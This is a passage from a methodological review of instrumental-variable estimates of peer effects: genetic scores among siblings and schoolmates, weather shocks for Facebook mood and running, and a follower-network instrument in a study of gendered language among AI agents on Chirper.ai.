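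### Full siblings

Cawley, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for Peer Effects Using Genetic Data*, studied 687 pairs of full siblings in Add Health, whom interviewers weighed and measured up to three times between the ages of 12 and 34. The score counted 32 variants and ranged from 18 to 39 in the sample. They estimated

ego's BMI = β₀ + β₁·(alter's score) + β₂·(ego's score) + controls,

with controls for age, sex, race, income, education, work, marriage and living arrangements. Ego's own score is the essential control, because full siblings share about half of their variants. The coefficient β₁ is the reduced form, the effect of alter's genes on ego by whatever route.

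Each extra risk variant in a sibling was associated with an extra 0.16 BMI units in ego, or about half a kilogram for someone 1.75 metres tall. Ego's chance of obesity was also 0.97 percentage points higher, in a sample where 26% were obese. Both estimates were statistically significant, and the BMI estimate was half the effect of a variant in ego's own genes.

The finding did not hold in the journal version, *Testing for family influences on obesity*. Cawley, Han and colleagues (2019) reported "no credible evidence" that a sibling's score affects a person's BMI once the regression includes that person's own score. They later added that the new estimates were small, so imprecision did not explain the null result.

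Some of the 2017 results already gave reason for doubt. Non-identical twins showed no effect, even though they grow up together at the same age. The estimate was 0.32 BMI units for non-white siblings but only 0.09 for white ones, a gap that population stratification could produce. The regressions controlled for broad racial categories but not for finer differences in ancestry, so alter's score may carry information about family circumstances that ego's score does not fully capture.

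The siblings' scores also correlated at 0.57, above the roughly 0.5 expected for full siblings whose parents are no more alike genetically than strangers. Cawley and colleagues considered whether errors in ego's score could explain their result, but random errors would have lowered the correlation to below 0.5. Ancestry is a more likely explanation, though it may not account for the whole change between the two versions.

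### When parents' genes shape the home

Siblings do not choose each other, but they share parents, whose genes may affect what the family eats and how it lives. Geneticists call the effect of one person's genes on another person *genetic nurture*. A child's expected score is the average of the two parents' scores, P, and the lottery of inheritance adds a random deviation:

ego's score = P + m₁  
alter's score = P + m₂

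If the parents' scores are unrelated, P accounts for half of the variance in children's scores. Among egos with the same score, P is then higher by a third of a point on average for each extra point in alter's score. If each point of P adds 0.30 units to ego's BMI through the home, the regression will show a sibling effect of 0.10 even when the siblings don't influence each other.

Conditioning on ego's genotype therefore accounts for the variants that ego shares with alter, but not for the parents' effect on the home. Conditioning on both parents' genotypes accounts for both, because once P is fixed, alter's score varies only through m₂, which is random. Giving each family its own baseline cannot replace the parents' genotypes. Within a pair, the siblings' scores are equally far from the family average in opposite directions, so the regression cannot separate the effect of ego's score from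 the effect of alter's.

Researchers have used parents' DNA to measure genetic nurture directly. *Social Background Effects on Educational Outcomes* describes how two teams did this in 2018 using the variants that parents carry but did not pass on, which can affect a child only through the environment. Augustine Kong's team found that these variants had about 30% as much effect on education as the variants that children inherit. Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2019), in *Using DNA From Mothers and Children to Study Parental Investment in Children's Educational Attainment*, found that mothers' genetic scores for education predicted their children's schooling with a standardised coefficient of 0.22, which fell to 0.11 after adjustment for the children's own scores.

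The evidence that parents' genes affect children's weight through the home environment is mixed. *The association between parental BMI and offspring adiposity* reports results consistent with mothers' genes affecting children's BMI in this way. Kong's team found no such effect using a genetic score for BMI, but did find that parents' genetic scores for education affected children's BMI.

Cawley, Han and colleagues (2020) applied their sibling method to schooling in *Sibling Correlation in Educational Attainment*. They had no parental DNA, so they controlled for parents' education instead. In 316 pairs, this reduced the sibling coefficient by about a third. The remaining coefficient implied that having a sibling whose genetic score was two standard deviations more favourable to schooling raised a person's chance of a college degree by about 8 percentage points. They concluded that some of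 the effect comes from the sibling. That is possible, but parents' education is a rough proxy for parents' genes, so controlling for it removes only part of the bias.

In 2017 the same researchers had given another reply, that an effect of parents' genes is also a peer effect, but from a different peer. This is fair if the question is whether relatives' genes affect ego, but it does not help show that alter influences ego.

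### Schoolmates in the same grade

Using schoolmates' genetic scores avoids the problem of shared parents. *Not only in my genes* (Brunello, Sanz-de-Galdeano and Terskaya, 2020) uses the average score of the other Add Health students in the same school and grade. Students choose their friends and, to some extent, their school, but their grade depends mostly on their date of birth. Comparing grades within a school therefore gives something close to random variation in peers' genes.

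The score weighted 97 variants by their estimated effects on BMI. The regressions controlled for the student's own score, differences between schools and between grades, family background, and ten measures of genetic ancestry. The sample had 4,450 students in 1996, when they were about 16, and 5,957 in 2008, when they were about 28. Grade-mates' scores were almost unrelated to 21 background characteristics, including the student's own score. In 96.5% of schools, the variation between grades was within the range that random assignment would produce.

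The table shows the change in the chance of obesity, in percentage points, when a score is one standard deviation higher. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Girls, about 16 | Boys, about 16 | Women, about 28 | Men, about 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-mates' average score | 2.8 (1.0) | −0.4 (1.0) | −0.8 (1.3) | −1.7 (1.2) |
| Own score | 6.0 (1.8) | 4.5 (1.7) | 8.0 (2.5) | 11.8 (2.0) |

The 2.8-point effect for girls is large, since only 12.6% of the girls were obese. It had disappeared by adulthood, when most former grade-mates had presumably stopped seeing each other. The effect of people's own genes, however, had grown by then.

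When boys and girls were analysed together, the teenage estimate was 1.2 points and not statistically significant, so the finding depends on analysing the sexes separately. There was some precedent for this in *Estimating Heterogeneous and Hierarchical Peer Effects on Body Weight Using Roommate Assignments* (Yakusheva, Kapinos and Eisenberg, 2014), which studied 1,596 first-year college students with assigned roommates and found peer influence on weight gain among women but little among men. That study did not use genes.

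### From a peer's genes to a peer's weight

Both research teams chose to report the reduced form. An instrumental-variable estimate would divide it by the first stage, which attributes the whole effect on ego to alter's weight. Cawley and colleagues argued against this step because ego may respond to alter's diet or exercise regardless of alter's weight. In that case, pleiotropy would bias the instrumental-variable estimate but not the reduced form.

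This is a good argument for reporting the reduced form, but the paper takes it too far by claiming that a correlation between alter's score and ego's weight "for any reason" is evidence of peer effects. The reduced form does not require exclusion, but it still requires independence, and shared ancestry and parents' genes can produce the correlation without any influence from alter.

The result of the extra step can be calculated from their 2017 table. Each sibling appears once as ego and once as alter, so the effect of a person's own score, 0.31 BMI units per variant, is also approximately the first stage. Its F-statistic is about 21, compared with less than 5 in every Framingham regression. The Wald ratio is 0.156/0.3135, or about 0.50, meaning that an extra kilogram in one sibling adds half a kilogram to another of the same height. For obesity the ratio is 0.0097/0.0136, so having an obese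 sibling would raise ego's chance of obesity by 71 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the strong first stage doesn't make it more credible.

Brunello and colleagues also warned that grade-mates' genes might act through smoking or other behaviour. Yet they used their result to estimate the effect of grade-mates' obesity, with the formula β₁/(β₁ + β₂), where β₁ is the effect of grade-mates' average score and β₂ is the effect of a student's own score. If everyone's score rises by one unit, the share of obese students rises by β₂ through their own genes and by β₁ through their peers' genes. The denominator is therefore a first stage for the whole grade, and the formula is a Wald ratio. It needs the exclusion assumption that grade-mates' genes affect a student only through grade-mates' obesity. For girls the ratio is about 0.32, so a rise of 10 percentage points in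 obesity among grade-mates would raise a girl's chance of obesity by about 3.2 points.

The formula also requires both coefficients to be on the same scale, but the regressions standardise individual scores and grade averages separately, and averages vary less than individual scores do. If the averages varied a third as much, raising grade-mates' average score by one standard deviation of individual scores would add 8.4 points to a girl's chance of obesity. That is more than the 6.0 points from her own score, and the ratio would be 0.58 instead of 0.32.

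Exclusion is harder to defend for a score than for a single gene, because it has to hold for every variant or the violations have to cancel out. Let γⱼ be the effect of variant j on alter's BMI, αⱼ its effect on ego by other routes, and b the true effect of alter's BMI on ego's. If the variants are equally common and people inherit them independently, the score gives

Wald ratio = b + (w₁α₁ + … + wₖαₖ) / (w₁γ₁ + … + wₖγₖ).

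The bias disappears if the positive and negative α's cancel out. But if many of the variants work through appetite and ego copies alter's eating, their α's would probably mostly have the same sign, and adding more variants would not remove the bias. Girls whose grade-mates had higher scores reported eating more unhealthy food, which could be a response to their friends' weight or to what their friends ate.

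The 97 variants in the grade-mates' score are also linked to smoking and schizophrenia. Cawley and colleagues checked the 32 variants in their score for other effects and found links mainly to conditions related to obesity, such as diabetes and high cholesterol. This is evidence against effects on unrelated diseases, but not against effects on appetite. With data on each variant, researchers could test whether different variants imply the same peer effect, but Add Health gave Cawley and colleagues only the total score.

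Cawley and colleagues suggested in 2017 that treating obesity may be more cost-effective than it appears, because the benefits spread to siblings. But the reduced form cannot show which treatments would also help siblings. If ego copies alter's eating, a treatment that reduces alter's weight without changing alter's meals would not help ego.

### Roommates, and a gene that changes the response

Li and Guo (2021), in *Peer Influence on Obesity*, instead used genes to see whose weight a roommate affected. They studied college students with randomly assigned roommates, and compared those whose roommates exercised often with those whose roommates did not. Among women with the version of the FTO gene linked to higher weight, those whose roommates exercised often were about three pounds (1.4 kg) lighter. The roommate's exercise made little difference to the weight of other women, or of men with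 either version.

FTO is a moderator here, meaning a variable that changes how strongly ego responds to alter. Let R be 1 if the roommate exercises often, and G be 1 if ego has the weight-prone version of the gene:

ego's weight = a + b·R + c·G + d·(R × G)

The roommate's effect is b for women without the weight-prone version and b + d for women with it. Li and Guo found that b was close to zero and b + d was about minus three pounds.

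An instrument for the roommate's exercise, R, would have to change R and affect ego in no other way. Ego's own FTO gene, G, meets neither condition. It is unrelated to R because roommates were assigned at random, and it affects ego's weight directly through c. The room assignment provides the variation that identifies the peer effect, and the gene only divides the egos into groups. Guo, Li and colleagues used the same kind of design for alcohol in *Peer Influence, Genetic Propensity, and Binge Drinking* (2015). They point out that random assignment also prevents people with certain genes from ending up with certain kinds of roommate. Without random assignment, a difference in response between genotypes would be difficult to interpret.

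Roommates were assigned at random, but the roommate effect may not be due to their exercise habits, since people who exercise often may also eat or sleep differently. The effect also appeared in only one of four groups defined by sex and genotype, so it needs to be replicated.

A natural next step would be to use the roommate's genetic score as the instrument and control for ego's own score. Random assignment of roommates would remove the choice of friends and the influence of shared parents. Researchers could similarly pair AI agents at random with partners that run on different models. The exclusion restriction would still be in doubt, as it is for siblings and schoolmates.

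## Weather as an instrument for the spread of mood and exercise

A gene acts on a person throughout a friendship, so its effects on their friend accumulate. Rain, by contrast, varies from day to day, and it can fall on one person while their friend in another city stays dry. Two large studies have used this variation to measure peer effects, one on the mood of Facebook posts and the other on how far people run.

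### Rain and the mood of Facebook posts

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, studied English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 most populous US cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. Christakis and Fowler, whose obesity findings had set off the Framingham dispute, were among the authors. Software that recognises emotional words marked each status update as positive, negative, both or neither. The researchers averaged the results by city and day, and estimated

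mood in a city = day effect + city effect + β·(rain there) + γ·(average mood of residents' friends) + error.

The day effect controls for holidays and national news, and the city effect for lasting differences between places. Rain where the friends live is the instrument used to estimate the peer effect, γ. In the first stage, a rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% (95% confidence interval 0.78% to 1.60%) and increased negative posts by 1.16% (0.78% to 1.55%). These intervals imply F-statistics of about 32 and 35, well above the customary threshold of 10.

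If rain in alter's city usually meant rain in ego's city too, the instrument would pick up the effect of ego's own weather. The main analysis therefore used only days when ego's city was dry. A second analysis used only wet days there and found effects just as strong. The table gives the dry-day estimates of how one extra post by a user changes the total number of posts by that user's friends.

| | Friends' positive posts | Friends' negative posts |
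|---|---|---|
| One more positive post | +1.75 (1.51 to 1.99) | −1.80 (−2.33 to −1.27) |
| One more negative post | −1.26 (−1.70 to −0.81) | +1.29 (1.19 to 1.38) |

Two checks support the finding. Future rain on a person's friends did not predict that person's current mood, and controlling for how often people wrote about the weather barely changed the estimates.

However, the effects are suspiciously large. A γ of 1.75 means that ego's mood changes 1.75 times as much as the average mood of ego's friends. If it rained on all of ego's friends and their positive posts fell by 1.19%, ego's would fall by about 2.1%, which is more than if it had rained on ego instead.

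Part of the explanation may be that rain changes both positive and negative posts. All four estimates use the same instrument, so they contain only two reduced forms, the effects of rain where a person's friends live on that person's positive posts and on their negative posts. The regressions divide each of these by two different first stages, which is why the rows of the table are in proportion (1.75/1.26 and 1.80/1.29 are both about 1.4). Each regression attributes the whole effect to one kind of friends' post. The regressions would produce the same table if all four true effects were half the size shown, so the study is better evidence that mood spreads than of how strongly it spreads.

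### Weather and running

Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, used five years of data from about 1.1 million people who ran about 359 million kilometres with fitness trackers. The platform automatically shared every run with the runner's friends, so runners could not choose which runs their friends saw. Weather records came from more than 47,000 stations in 196 countries.

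Aral and Nicolaides selected pairs of friends who lived in cities with uncorrelated weather, rather than selecting dry days. This left between 600,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on the regression. They also controlled for ego's own weather. They used bands of rainfall and temperature in the friends' cities as instruments, because people run less as rain increases and run most at moderate temperatures. The first stage was strong, with F-statistics from 216 to 430.

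An extra kilometre run by friends led a runner to run an extra 0.3 km on the same day, and an extra 10 minutes led to an extra 3 minutes. The effect shrank over the following two days. An ordinary regression estimated the effect at about 0.6 km per kilometre, and it overstated peer effects by 72% to 81% across the measures of running. Less active runners influenced more active ones more than the reverse, and men did not influence women.

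Neither friends' future runs nor the runs of people unconnected to ego had an effect on ego. Another test found no significant disagreement among the estimates from different weather instruments. As with genetic variants, though, such a test can miss a violation that all the instruments share.

The estimate applies to friends in different cities and mostly reflects compliers, the people who skip runs in bad weather. Aral and Nicolaides had no record of when runners looked at their friends' runs, so weak influence in some pairs may only mean that the runner being influenced rarely checked the app.

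### Why a passing shock carries less history

Both studies compare the same people or cities on different days, so lasting traits, including those that led people to become friends, drop out of the comparison. Ego cannot change the weather, which avoids the reflection problem. Today's rain cannot have changed alter's behaviour yesterday, so earlier influence distorts the estimate only if wet days tend to follow one another.

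Let b be the effect of alter's behaviour on ego the same day, and k the share of any change that ego keeps until the next day. Let r measure how well today's rain predicts yesterday's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If rain changes alter's behaviour by f on the day it falls, and only one earlier day matters, the reduced form is

b·f + k·b·f·r,

and dividing by the first stage, f, gives

Wald ratio = b·(1 + k·r).

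A fixed gene has r = 1. With b = 0.10 and k = 0.80, as in the earlier example of a gene and two periods, the ratio is 0.18. It would be 0.124 with r = 0.3, and the true 0.10 with r = 0. Researchers can also control for yesterday's rain in alter's city, which is practical because a wet day often follows a dry one, whereas the gene–age terms in Framingham hardly differed from one exam to the next. Each new day's weather provides the additional instrument that O'Malley and colleagues had to get from another genetic variant.

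Longer wet spells are harder to control for. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) quotes a warning from the social scientist Jonathan Mellon that many studies of rain and election turnout control for the usual weather on that date, but election-day weather also correlates with the weather of the past week or month. The Facebook equation has the same problem, since neither a national day effect nor a fixed city effect controls for a wet month in one city.

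Weather also moves between cities, which can invalidate the instrument on some days. Aral and Nicolaides found that Chicago's weather today is typically uncorrelated with Boston's today but correlated with Boston's tomorrow and the day after. They therefore treated Chicago's weather today as a valid instrument for how its runners influence Boston's today and three days from now, but not for the two days between. Forecasts could still bias the estimate for today, because some Bostonians who know that Chicago's rain will reach them tomorrow may run today instead, which would make the peer effect look smaller than it is.

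The dry-day restriction in the Facebook study is a weaker safeguard, because a user's own city may be dry but overcast when it rains on friends nearby. *Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (2017), which Coviello and Fowler also worked on, found that temperature, humidity and cloud cover each predict the mood of posts, as rain does. The wet-day results are somewhat reassuring, because nearly all wet days are cloudy, but rain in the user's city could still be heavier when it is also raining on nearby friends.

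Correlated weather also makes estimates look more precise than they are. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed in simulations that when both rainfall and trends in the outcome are similar in neighbouring places, standard tests can find a statistically significant effect where none exists in up to 99% of cases. The running study has 9.5 to 12 million observations per regression, but everyone in a city shares the same weather, so there are far fewer independent weather shocks.

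### Mellon's catalogue of other routes

Mellon argues more broadly that weather affects too many things to be a valid instrument for any one of them. His 2020 draft reviewed 185 social science studies, 111 of which used weather as an instrument, and found 137 variables that researchers had linked to weather. A later version counted at least 195 variables for which weather had served as an instrument, according to the World Bank's *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV*. Each variable is a possible exclusion violation for studies that use weather as an instrument for another. For instance, if rain directly lowers both farm income and turnout at protests, a study that uses rain to measure the effect of income on protest would mix that effect with rain's direct effect on turnout.

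Gallen and Raymond (2021), in *Broken Instruments*, reached a similar conclusion from about 960 economics papers published between 1995 and 2019. They found weather used as an instrument for farm productivity, energy prices, pollution, migration and even managers' moods. Heather Sarsons's study of riots in India, as reported by a Harvard blog, shows how such a violation can be detected. She looked at districts downstream of dams, where income depends much less on rain. Rain still predicted riots there, so it must have affected them through something other than income.

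Most studies in Mellon's catalogue measure the outcome where the rain falls, but the peer studies measure it in another city. Rain in Chicago may slow traffic, damage crops and keep voters at home, but these effects matter for a runner in Boston only if they reach Boston. According to *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022), Mellon quotes the idea that a good instrument should have a "certain ridiculousness", meaning that its link with the outcome looks absurd until someone explains the route. The peer designs do fairly well by this standard, because the idea that rain in Chicago shortens a run in Boston sounds absurd until one learns that the runners are friends.

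Changes in energy and food prices cross city boundaries, but the day effects remove any change that is the same everywhere. A price change or news story could still cause bias if it affected people with friends in the rainy city more than other people. The more serious sources of bias involve the alter, because friends notice more about each other than the behaviour under study.

One such route on Facebook is the number of posts. In *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity*, Minor, Moro and Obradovich (2023) analysed more than 3.5 billion Facebook and Twitter posts from 2009 to 2016 and found that people post more in bad weather. The Association for Psychological Science's *Worse Weather Pushes People to Social Media* reports that activity in Boston rose by 4.5% when temperatures were below freezing. This increase is not the effect of rain alone, but it is several times larger than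 the change in mood that Coviello and colleagues relied on. Friends in bad weather may therefore take up more of ego's feed. Coviello and colleagues measured the share of posts that were positive or negative, so a higher volume does not by itself change alter's measured mood, but it can still change ego's.

Controlling for the number of alter's posts might not solve this. Gallen and Raymond show that controlling for a second variable that the instrument affects can create a new bias, the same collider problem that arises from controlling for alter's earlier BMI. This could happen here if bad news about a mutual friend made alter post more and ego post more gloomily.

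The running platform reports only runs, so ego has less to react to, but a friend kept indoors by rain may still spend the evening messaging ego, who would otherwise have gone for a run. Researchers could adapt Sarsons's test by looking at friends who run in any weather. If rain on those friends still predicted how far ego ran, the rain would have to be affecting ego through something other than the friends' running.

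### Local, brief and narrow

An outside shock is most useful for measuring spread if it reaches alter but not ego, ends quickly, and changes only the behaviour under study. Weather can fail the first requirement when ego and alter belong to the same national audience. A 2016 study by Duncan Gilchrist and Emily Sands used weather on a film's opening weekend to estimate how attendance that weekend affects ticket sales a week later. Good weather keeps people out of cinemas, but some go the following weekend instead, and studios may adjust their advertising in the meantime. Both responses would affect later sales even if friends had no influence on each other.

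Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity*, tested how sensitive that result is to flaws in the instrument. With a perfect instrument, a weak opening weekend raises the chance of a weak second weekend by between 4 and 87 percentage points. The range is wide because their method lets the effect vary freely between films and assumes very little about how films that opened well would have done after a weak opening. They sorted opening weekends into five equal groups by weather. If a film's underlying prospects changed its chance of falling into a given group from 20% to 21.5%, for example, the data would be consistent with no peer effect. The Facebook and running studies avoid the problem of postponed visits by separating ego from alter by place, but this does not show that their estimates would hold under a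 violation of that size.

A brief shock should also be hard to predict. The World Bank article makes this point about lightning, which economists have used as an instrument for mobile coverage, electricity and internet access. Residents can't predict the next strike, but they can learn how often lightning strikes their area and build accordingly. The timing of a single strike is therefore a better instrument than an area's average strike rate. Likewise, an unusually wet day is a better instrument than a wet climate.

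Weather is weakest on the third requirement. Good running weather changes distance, pace, duration and calories burned together, yet Aral and Nicolaides estimated a separate peer effect for each, using weather as the instrument every time. Taken literally, their four exclusion assumptions contradict one another, because each requires weather to affect ego through only one measure. The results can be read as four measures of one effect, that of friends' running in general, but they cannot show whether ego responds to a friend's distance or speed. A service outage that affects only some AI agents could be more local and briefer than rain, but it would have the same problem because it would stop all of those agents' activities at the same time.

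## Chirper.ai: an instrumental-variable estimate in a network of AI agents

Chirper.ai is a social platform similar to X on which every user is an AI agent. A person creates each agent by writing a backstory, a short description of its identity and interests, and the agent then posts, replies and follows other accounts on its own. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, by Faezeh Fadaei, Jenny Carla Moran and Taha Yasseri, examines whether agents take on the gendered language of the accounts they follow. Here the alters are these followed accounts, or ego's followees. The researchers built their instrument from the network itself, unlike the weather instrument for human friends, which comes from outside the network.

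### From posts to an equation

The raw data cover 74,889 agents, more than 140 million posts and about 1.6 million follow events between 1 May 2023 and 28 April 2024. Fadaei and colleagues kept the 20,080 agents that posted mainly in English and had written at least 100 posts. They left out comments and reposts and merged each agent's original posts from the same week into one text, which gave 287,849 texts over 52 weeks. By the last week, these agents had formed 824,505 follow ties with one another, about 41 each.

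GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each text from 0 (most masculine language) to 100 (most feminine). The scores reflect stereotypes about subject matter as well as style. For example, one agent's posts about extreme sports and a business meeting scored 20, while texts full of feelings and personal experiences scored between 70 and 85.

The researchers then estimated

change in ego's score = φ·(ego's score last week) + γ·(followees' average score last week) + agent effect + week effect + error.

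The agent and week effects play the same role as the city and day effects in the Facebook study. The self effect, φ, is negative because an agent with an unusually high score one week tends to fall back the next. Scores and weekly changes are each measured in their own standard deviations, so a peer effect, γ, of 0.10 means that when followees' average score is one standard deviation higher, ego's weekly change is 0.10 standard deviations higher. The researchers estimated the equation separately for six eight-week windows and a final four-week window.

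### An instrument from two steps away

To deal with mutual influence and shared shocks, Fadaei and colleagues built an instrument from the accounts that ego's followees follow. If ego follows J and J follows K, then K is two steps away, as long as K is not ego and ego does not follow K directly. The instrument is the average score of all two-step accounts, apparently in the same week as the followees' average. It is valid only if two-step accounts affect ego's language solely through the followees' language.

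The idea of using peers of peers comes from research on human networks. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, studied how much time American school students spent on sports, arts and clubs. In their model,

student's activity = a + b·(friends' average activity) + c·(own family background) + d·(friends' average family background) + error.

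Suppose student I has one friend, J, who has one friend, K, and students I and K are not friends. If K's family background rises by one unit, K's activity rises by c. J's activity rises by b·c in response to K's activity, and by d in response to K's background. Student I's activity changes by b·(b·c + d), only because J's activity changes. Dividing the effect on student I by the effect on J gives b, the peer effect. This solves the reflection problem as long as some friends of friends are not friends, and b·c + d is not zero.

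Using peers of peers as instruments does not remove the bias from homophily. Bramoullé and colleagues give the example of popular students who befriend one another and also join more activities. If popularity varies within a school and researchers cannot measure it, the method gives the wrong answer. *Peer Effects in Networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2020) repeats that peers of peers provide valid instruments only once researchers have dealt with homophily and common causes in some other way.

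The Chirper study also changed the instrument from a characteristic, the students' family background, to the behaviour under study, the agents' language. In the student model, hidden influences on I and K may be correlated without causing bias, because they do not affect K's family background. K's language on Chirper, however, reflects every hidden influence on K. If any of them also affects ego, the instrument is invalid. Du and colleagues, who adapt the method to neural networks, use only the features of second-order neighbours. *Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) also uses characteristics, but takes them from a second network. Its instrument for a student's friends is the characteristics of those friends' classmates who are not the student's own classmates.

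The printed first-stage equation leaves out ego's own previous score, which the second stage includes. Two-stage least squares needs the same controls in both stages, so the omission would bias the estimate unless it is only a mistake in the write-up.

### The estimates

The table shows the peer effect in each window. An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

| Weeks | Ordinary estimate | Instrumental estimate | First-stage F | Wu–Hausman p-value |
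|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03* | −0.07 | 809 | 0.079 |
| 9–16 | −0.02* | −0.79 | 6.8 | 0.147 |
| 17–24 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 48 | 0.63 |
| 25–32 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1,395 | 0.57 |
| 33–40 | 0.02* | 0.07* | 6,287 | 0.002 |
| 41–48 | 0.05* | 0.25* | 975 | 0.000003 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 29 | 0.097 |

The evidence for a peer effect comes from weeks 33 to 48. Both instrumental estimates for those weeks are significant at the 0.1% level, so they are unlikely to be chance findings from testing seven windows. Their F-statistics are far above the strict threshold of 104.7 that Lee, McCrary and colleagues calculated. In weeks 9 to 16 the instrument was weak, so the estimate of −0.79 is uninformative. Those weeks ran from late June to late August 2023, and the platform changed its underlying models around July.

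The design has several strengths. Agent effects remove stable differences between agents, such as a backstory that makes an agent write about cats all year and follow others that do the same. Week effects remove platform-wide events. The one-week lag is meant to ensure that followees' scores come before ego's change. The instrument further protects against feedback, because a followee may have picked up its language from ego, but a two-step account that never reads ego cannot have.

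This protection is only partial. Two-step accounts may also follow ego, and *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that 42.8% of follow ties on Chirper were mutual. The agent effects also weaken the lag's protection because they compare each week with the average for the whole window, which includes later weeks, when followees may already have responded to ego.

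### What the F-statistic and the Wu–Hausman test show

A large F-statistic shows that two-step accounts' scores predict followees' scores, but not why. The language of a followee J may resemble that of a two-step account K because J reads K, because J chose to follow a similar account (homophily), or because both were writing about the same topic. All three raise F, but the last two can also link K to ego other than through J.

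The F-statistics are probably also too large. The researchers allowed for correlation within each agent's observations, but different agents share followees and two-step accounts. This leaves fewer independent observations than the number of agents suggests, as with runners who share a city's weather. Tchuente warns that instruments based on the characteristics of friends of friends tend to be weak in tightly clustered networks. Chirper is tightly clustered, so an F of 6,287 more likely reflects correlated language among connected agents than a network well suited to the method.

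The Wu–Hausman test checks whether the ordinary and instrumental estimates differ by more than chance. They clearly do in weeks 33–40 and 41–48. If the instrument is valid, the difference means that the ordinary estimate is biased. But the test assumes that the instrument is valid, and an invalid one could also produce the difference. A high p-value does not show that the ordinary estimate is right. In weeks 9–16 the two estimates differ by 0.77, but the instrumental one is too imprecise for the test to detect a difference.

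Surprisingly, the instrument increased the estimate on Chirper, multiplying it by 3.5 in one window and by 5 in the next. In the running study, the instrument reduced the estimated peer effect, as one would expect if homophily and common causes had inflated it. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports experiments in 134 Honduran villages, where researchers randomly assigned people to groups and used fellow members' existing traits as instruments for those members' contributions to a shared pot. The instrumental estimates for the same round were close to zero.

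Errors in the scores offer a favourable explanation. Random error in followees' scores pulls the ordinary estimate towards zero, and an instrument with unrelated errors corrects this. The weekly texts contain only about five posts on average, so some random error is likely. But a simple model shows that the same results could arise without any influence:

followees' average = *c* + noise  
two-step average = *c* + separate noise  
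change in ego's score = *d*·*c* + separate noise

If *c* accounts for a share *s* of the variance in the followees' average, the ordinary estimate is *s*·*d* and the instrumental estimate is *d*. With *d* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.20, these are 0.05 and 0.25, which match the estimates for weeks 41–48. In the favourable interpretation, *c* is the followees' true language and *d* is the peer effect. But *c* could also be a topic that ego, its followees and the two-step accounts all took up separately, in which case the peer effect is zero. With enough data, F would be large and the Wu–Hausman test would reject in both cases.

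The size of the two-step groups makes a shared topic more plausible. An agent with 41 followees, each with 41 of its own, could have well over a thousand two-step accounts. Averaging a thousand scores almost cancels out changes peculiar to one account. Most of what remains is changes that many accounts share, along with changes in which accounts ego and its followees follow. The week effects remove the shared changes only if they are the same across the whole platform.

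### Routes that bypass followees

Agents can read posts by accounts they do not follow. According to Hashemi and Macy, they can search for posts by keyword, list trending posts by topic and retrieve posts that mention them. The platform also offers each agent a small set of possible actions, such as liking particular posts, usually drawn from recent activity. Any of these could show ego a post by a two-step account.

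Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, used Chirper data on about 75,000 agents to test how well follow ties predict what agents see. They assumed that each agent saw everything its followees posted, and found that this measure of exposure had no meaningful correlation with the agents' likes or comments. An agent may read a post without reacting to it, so follow ties may still predict what agents see. If they don't, the average score of ego's followees is a poor measure of what ego reads, and an account two steps away may be as visible to ego as one it follows.

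Reposts could also violate exclusion. If J reposts K, ego may read K's words on J's page. The study scored only original posts, so ego could respond to K's language without any change in J's measured language.

Homophily is also a problem if agents' interests change. Hashemi and Macy found that the accounts an agent followed were on average 1.91 times as similar to it in content as those it did not follow. Suppose ego becomes interested in extreme sports, follows several accounts on the subject and writes about it more the next week. Its followees' average score falls before its own does, as if they had influenced it. The instrument falls too, because the new followees follow other sports accounts. The agent effects cannot remove this bias, since ego's interest has changed. Controlling for ego's previous score cannot remove it either, because a handful of posts measures an agent's interests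 imprecisely.

In the study, sorting by gendered language varied over the year. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new tie by 17.5%. In weeks 17–32, dissimilar agents were slightly more likely to connect. Towards the end of the year, agents again tended to follow similar accounts. Fadaei and colleagues describe agents as first choosing similar accounts and later adapting to them, but the return of sorting makes the later influence estimates harder to interpret.

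Shared events could have a similar effect. Weeks 33–40 included Christmas and New Year. If family-themed agents wrote warm holiday messages and finance-themed agents did not, scores would have risen together in one part of the network. The week effects would remove only the average rise across the platform.

Other evidence of influence between Chirper agents has the same weakness. Hashemi and Macy report that connected agents' posts became about six times as similar over a year, and that the increase also occurred among 4,805 agents without backstories. Influence could explain this, but agents following the same trends could too.

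### Scores carried across silent weeks

A complete record for 20,080 agents over 52 weeks would contain 1,044,160 weekly scores, but the researchers had texts for only 28% of those agent-weeks. When an agent did not post, they carried its last score forward, and they used its first score for all earlier weeks. The regression includes agents only once they follow someone, so the share of filled scores in it may be below 72%, but it is probably still large.

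Carrying a score forward makes ego's change zero in a silent week and puts the whole change in the week when it posts again. A followee's score may also be several weeks old. The self effects suggest that this matters. An agent that returned fully to its usual level every week would have a φ of about −1 before standardisation. With that φ, the standardised estimate of −2.56 for weeks 17–24 implies that weekly changes varied only about 0.4 times as much as the scores. Many carried-forward weeks would produce this result, but so would large stable differences between agents.

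Carrying scores backward is more harmful because it reverses the order of events. Suppose ego's language changes in week 34, and a followee, J, posts for the first time in week 36 after reading ego. The filling procedure also assigns J's week-36 score to week 33, so in the regression J's language appears to precede ego's change, even though ego influenced J. Fadaei and colleagues call their treatment of missing data conservative because it probably makes agents' language look more stable than it was. Even if it does, that does not make the peer-effect estimate conservative.

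### One model scores every agent

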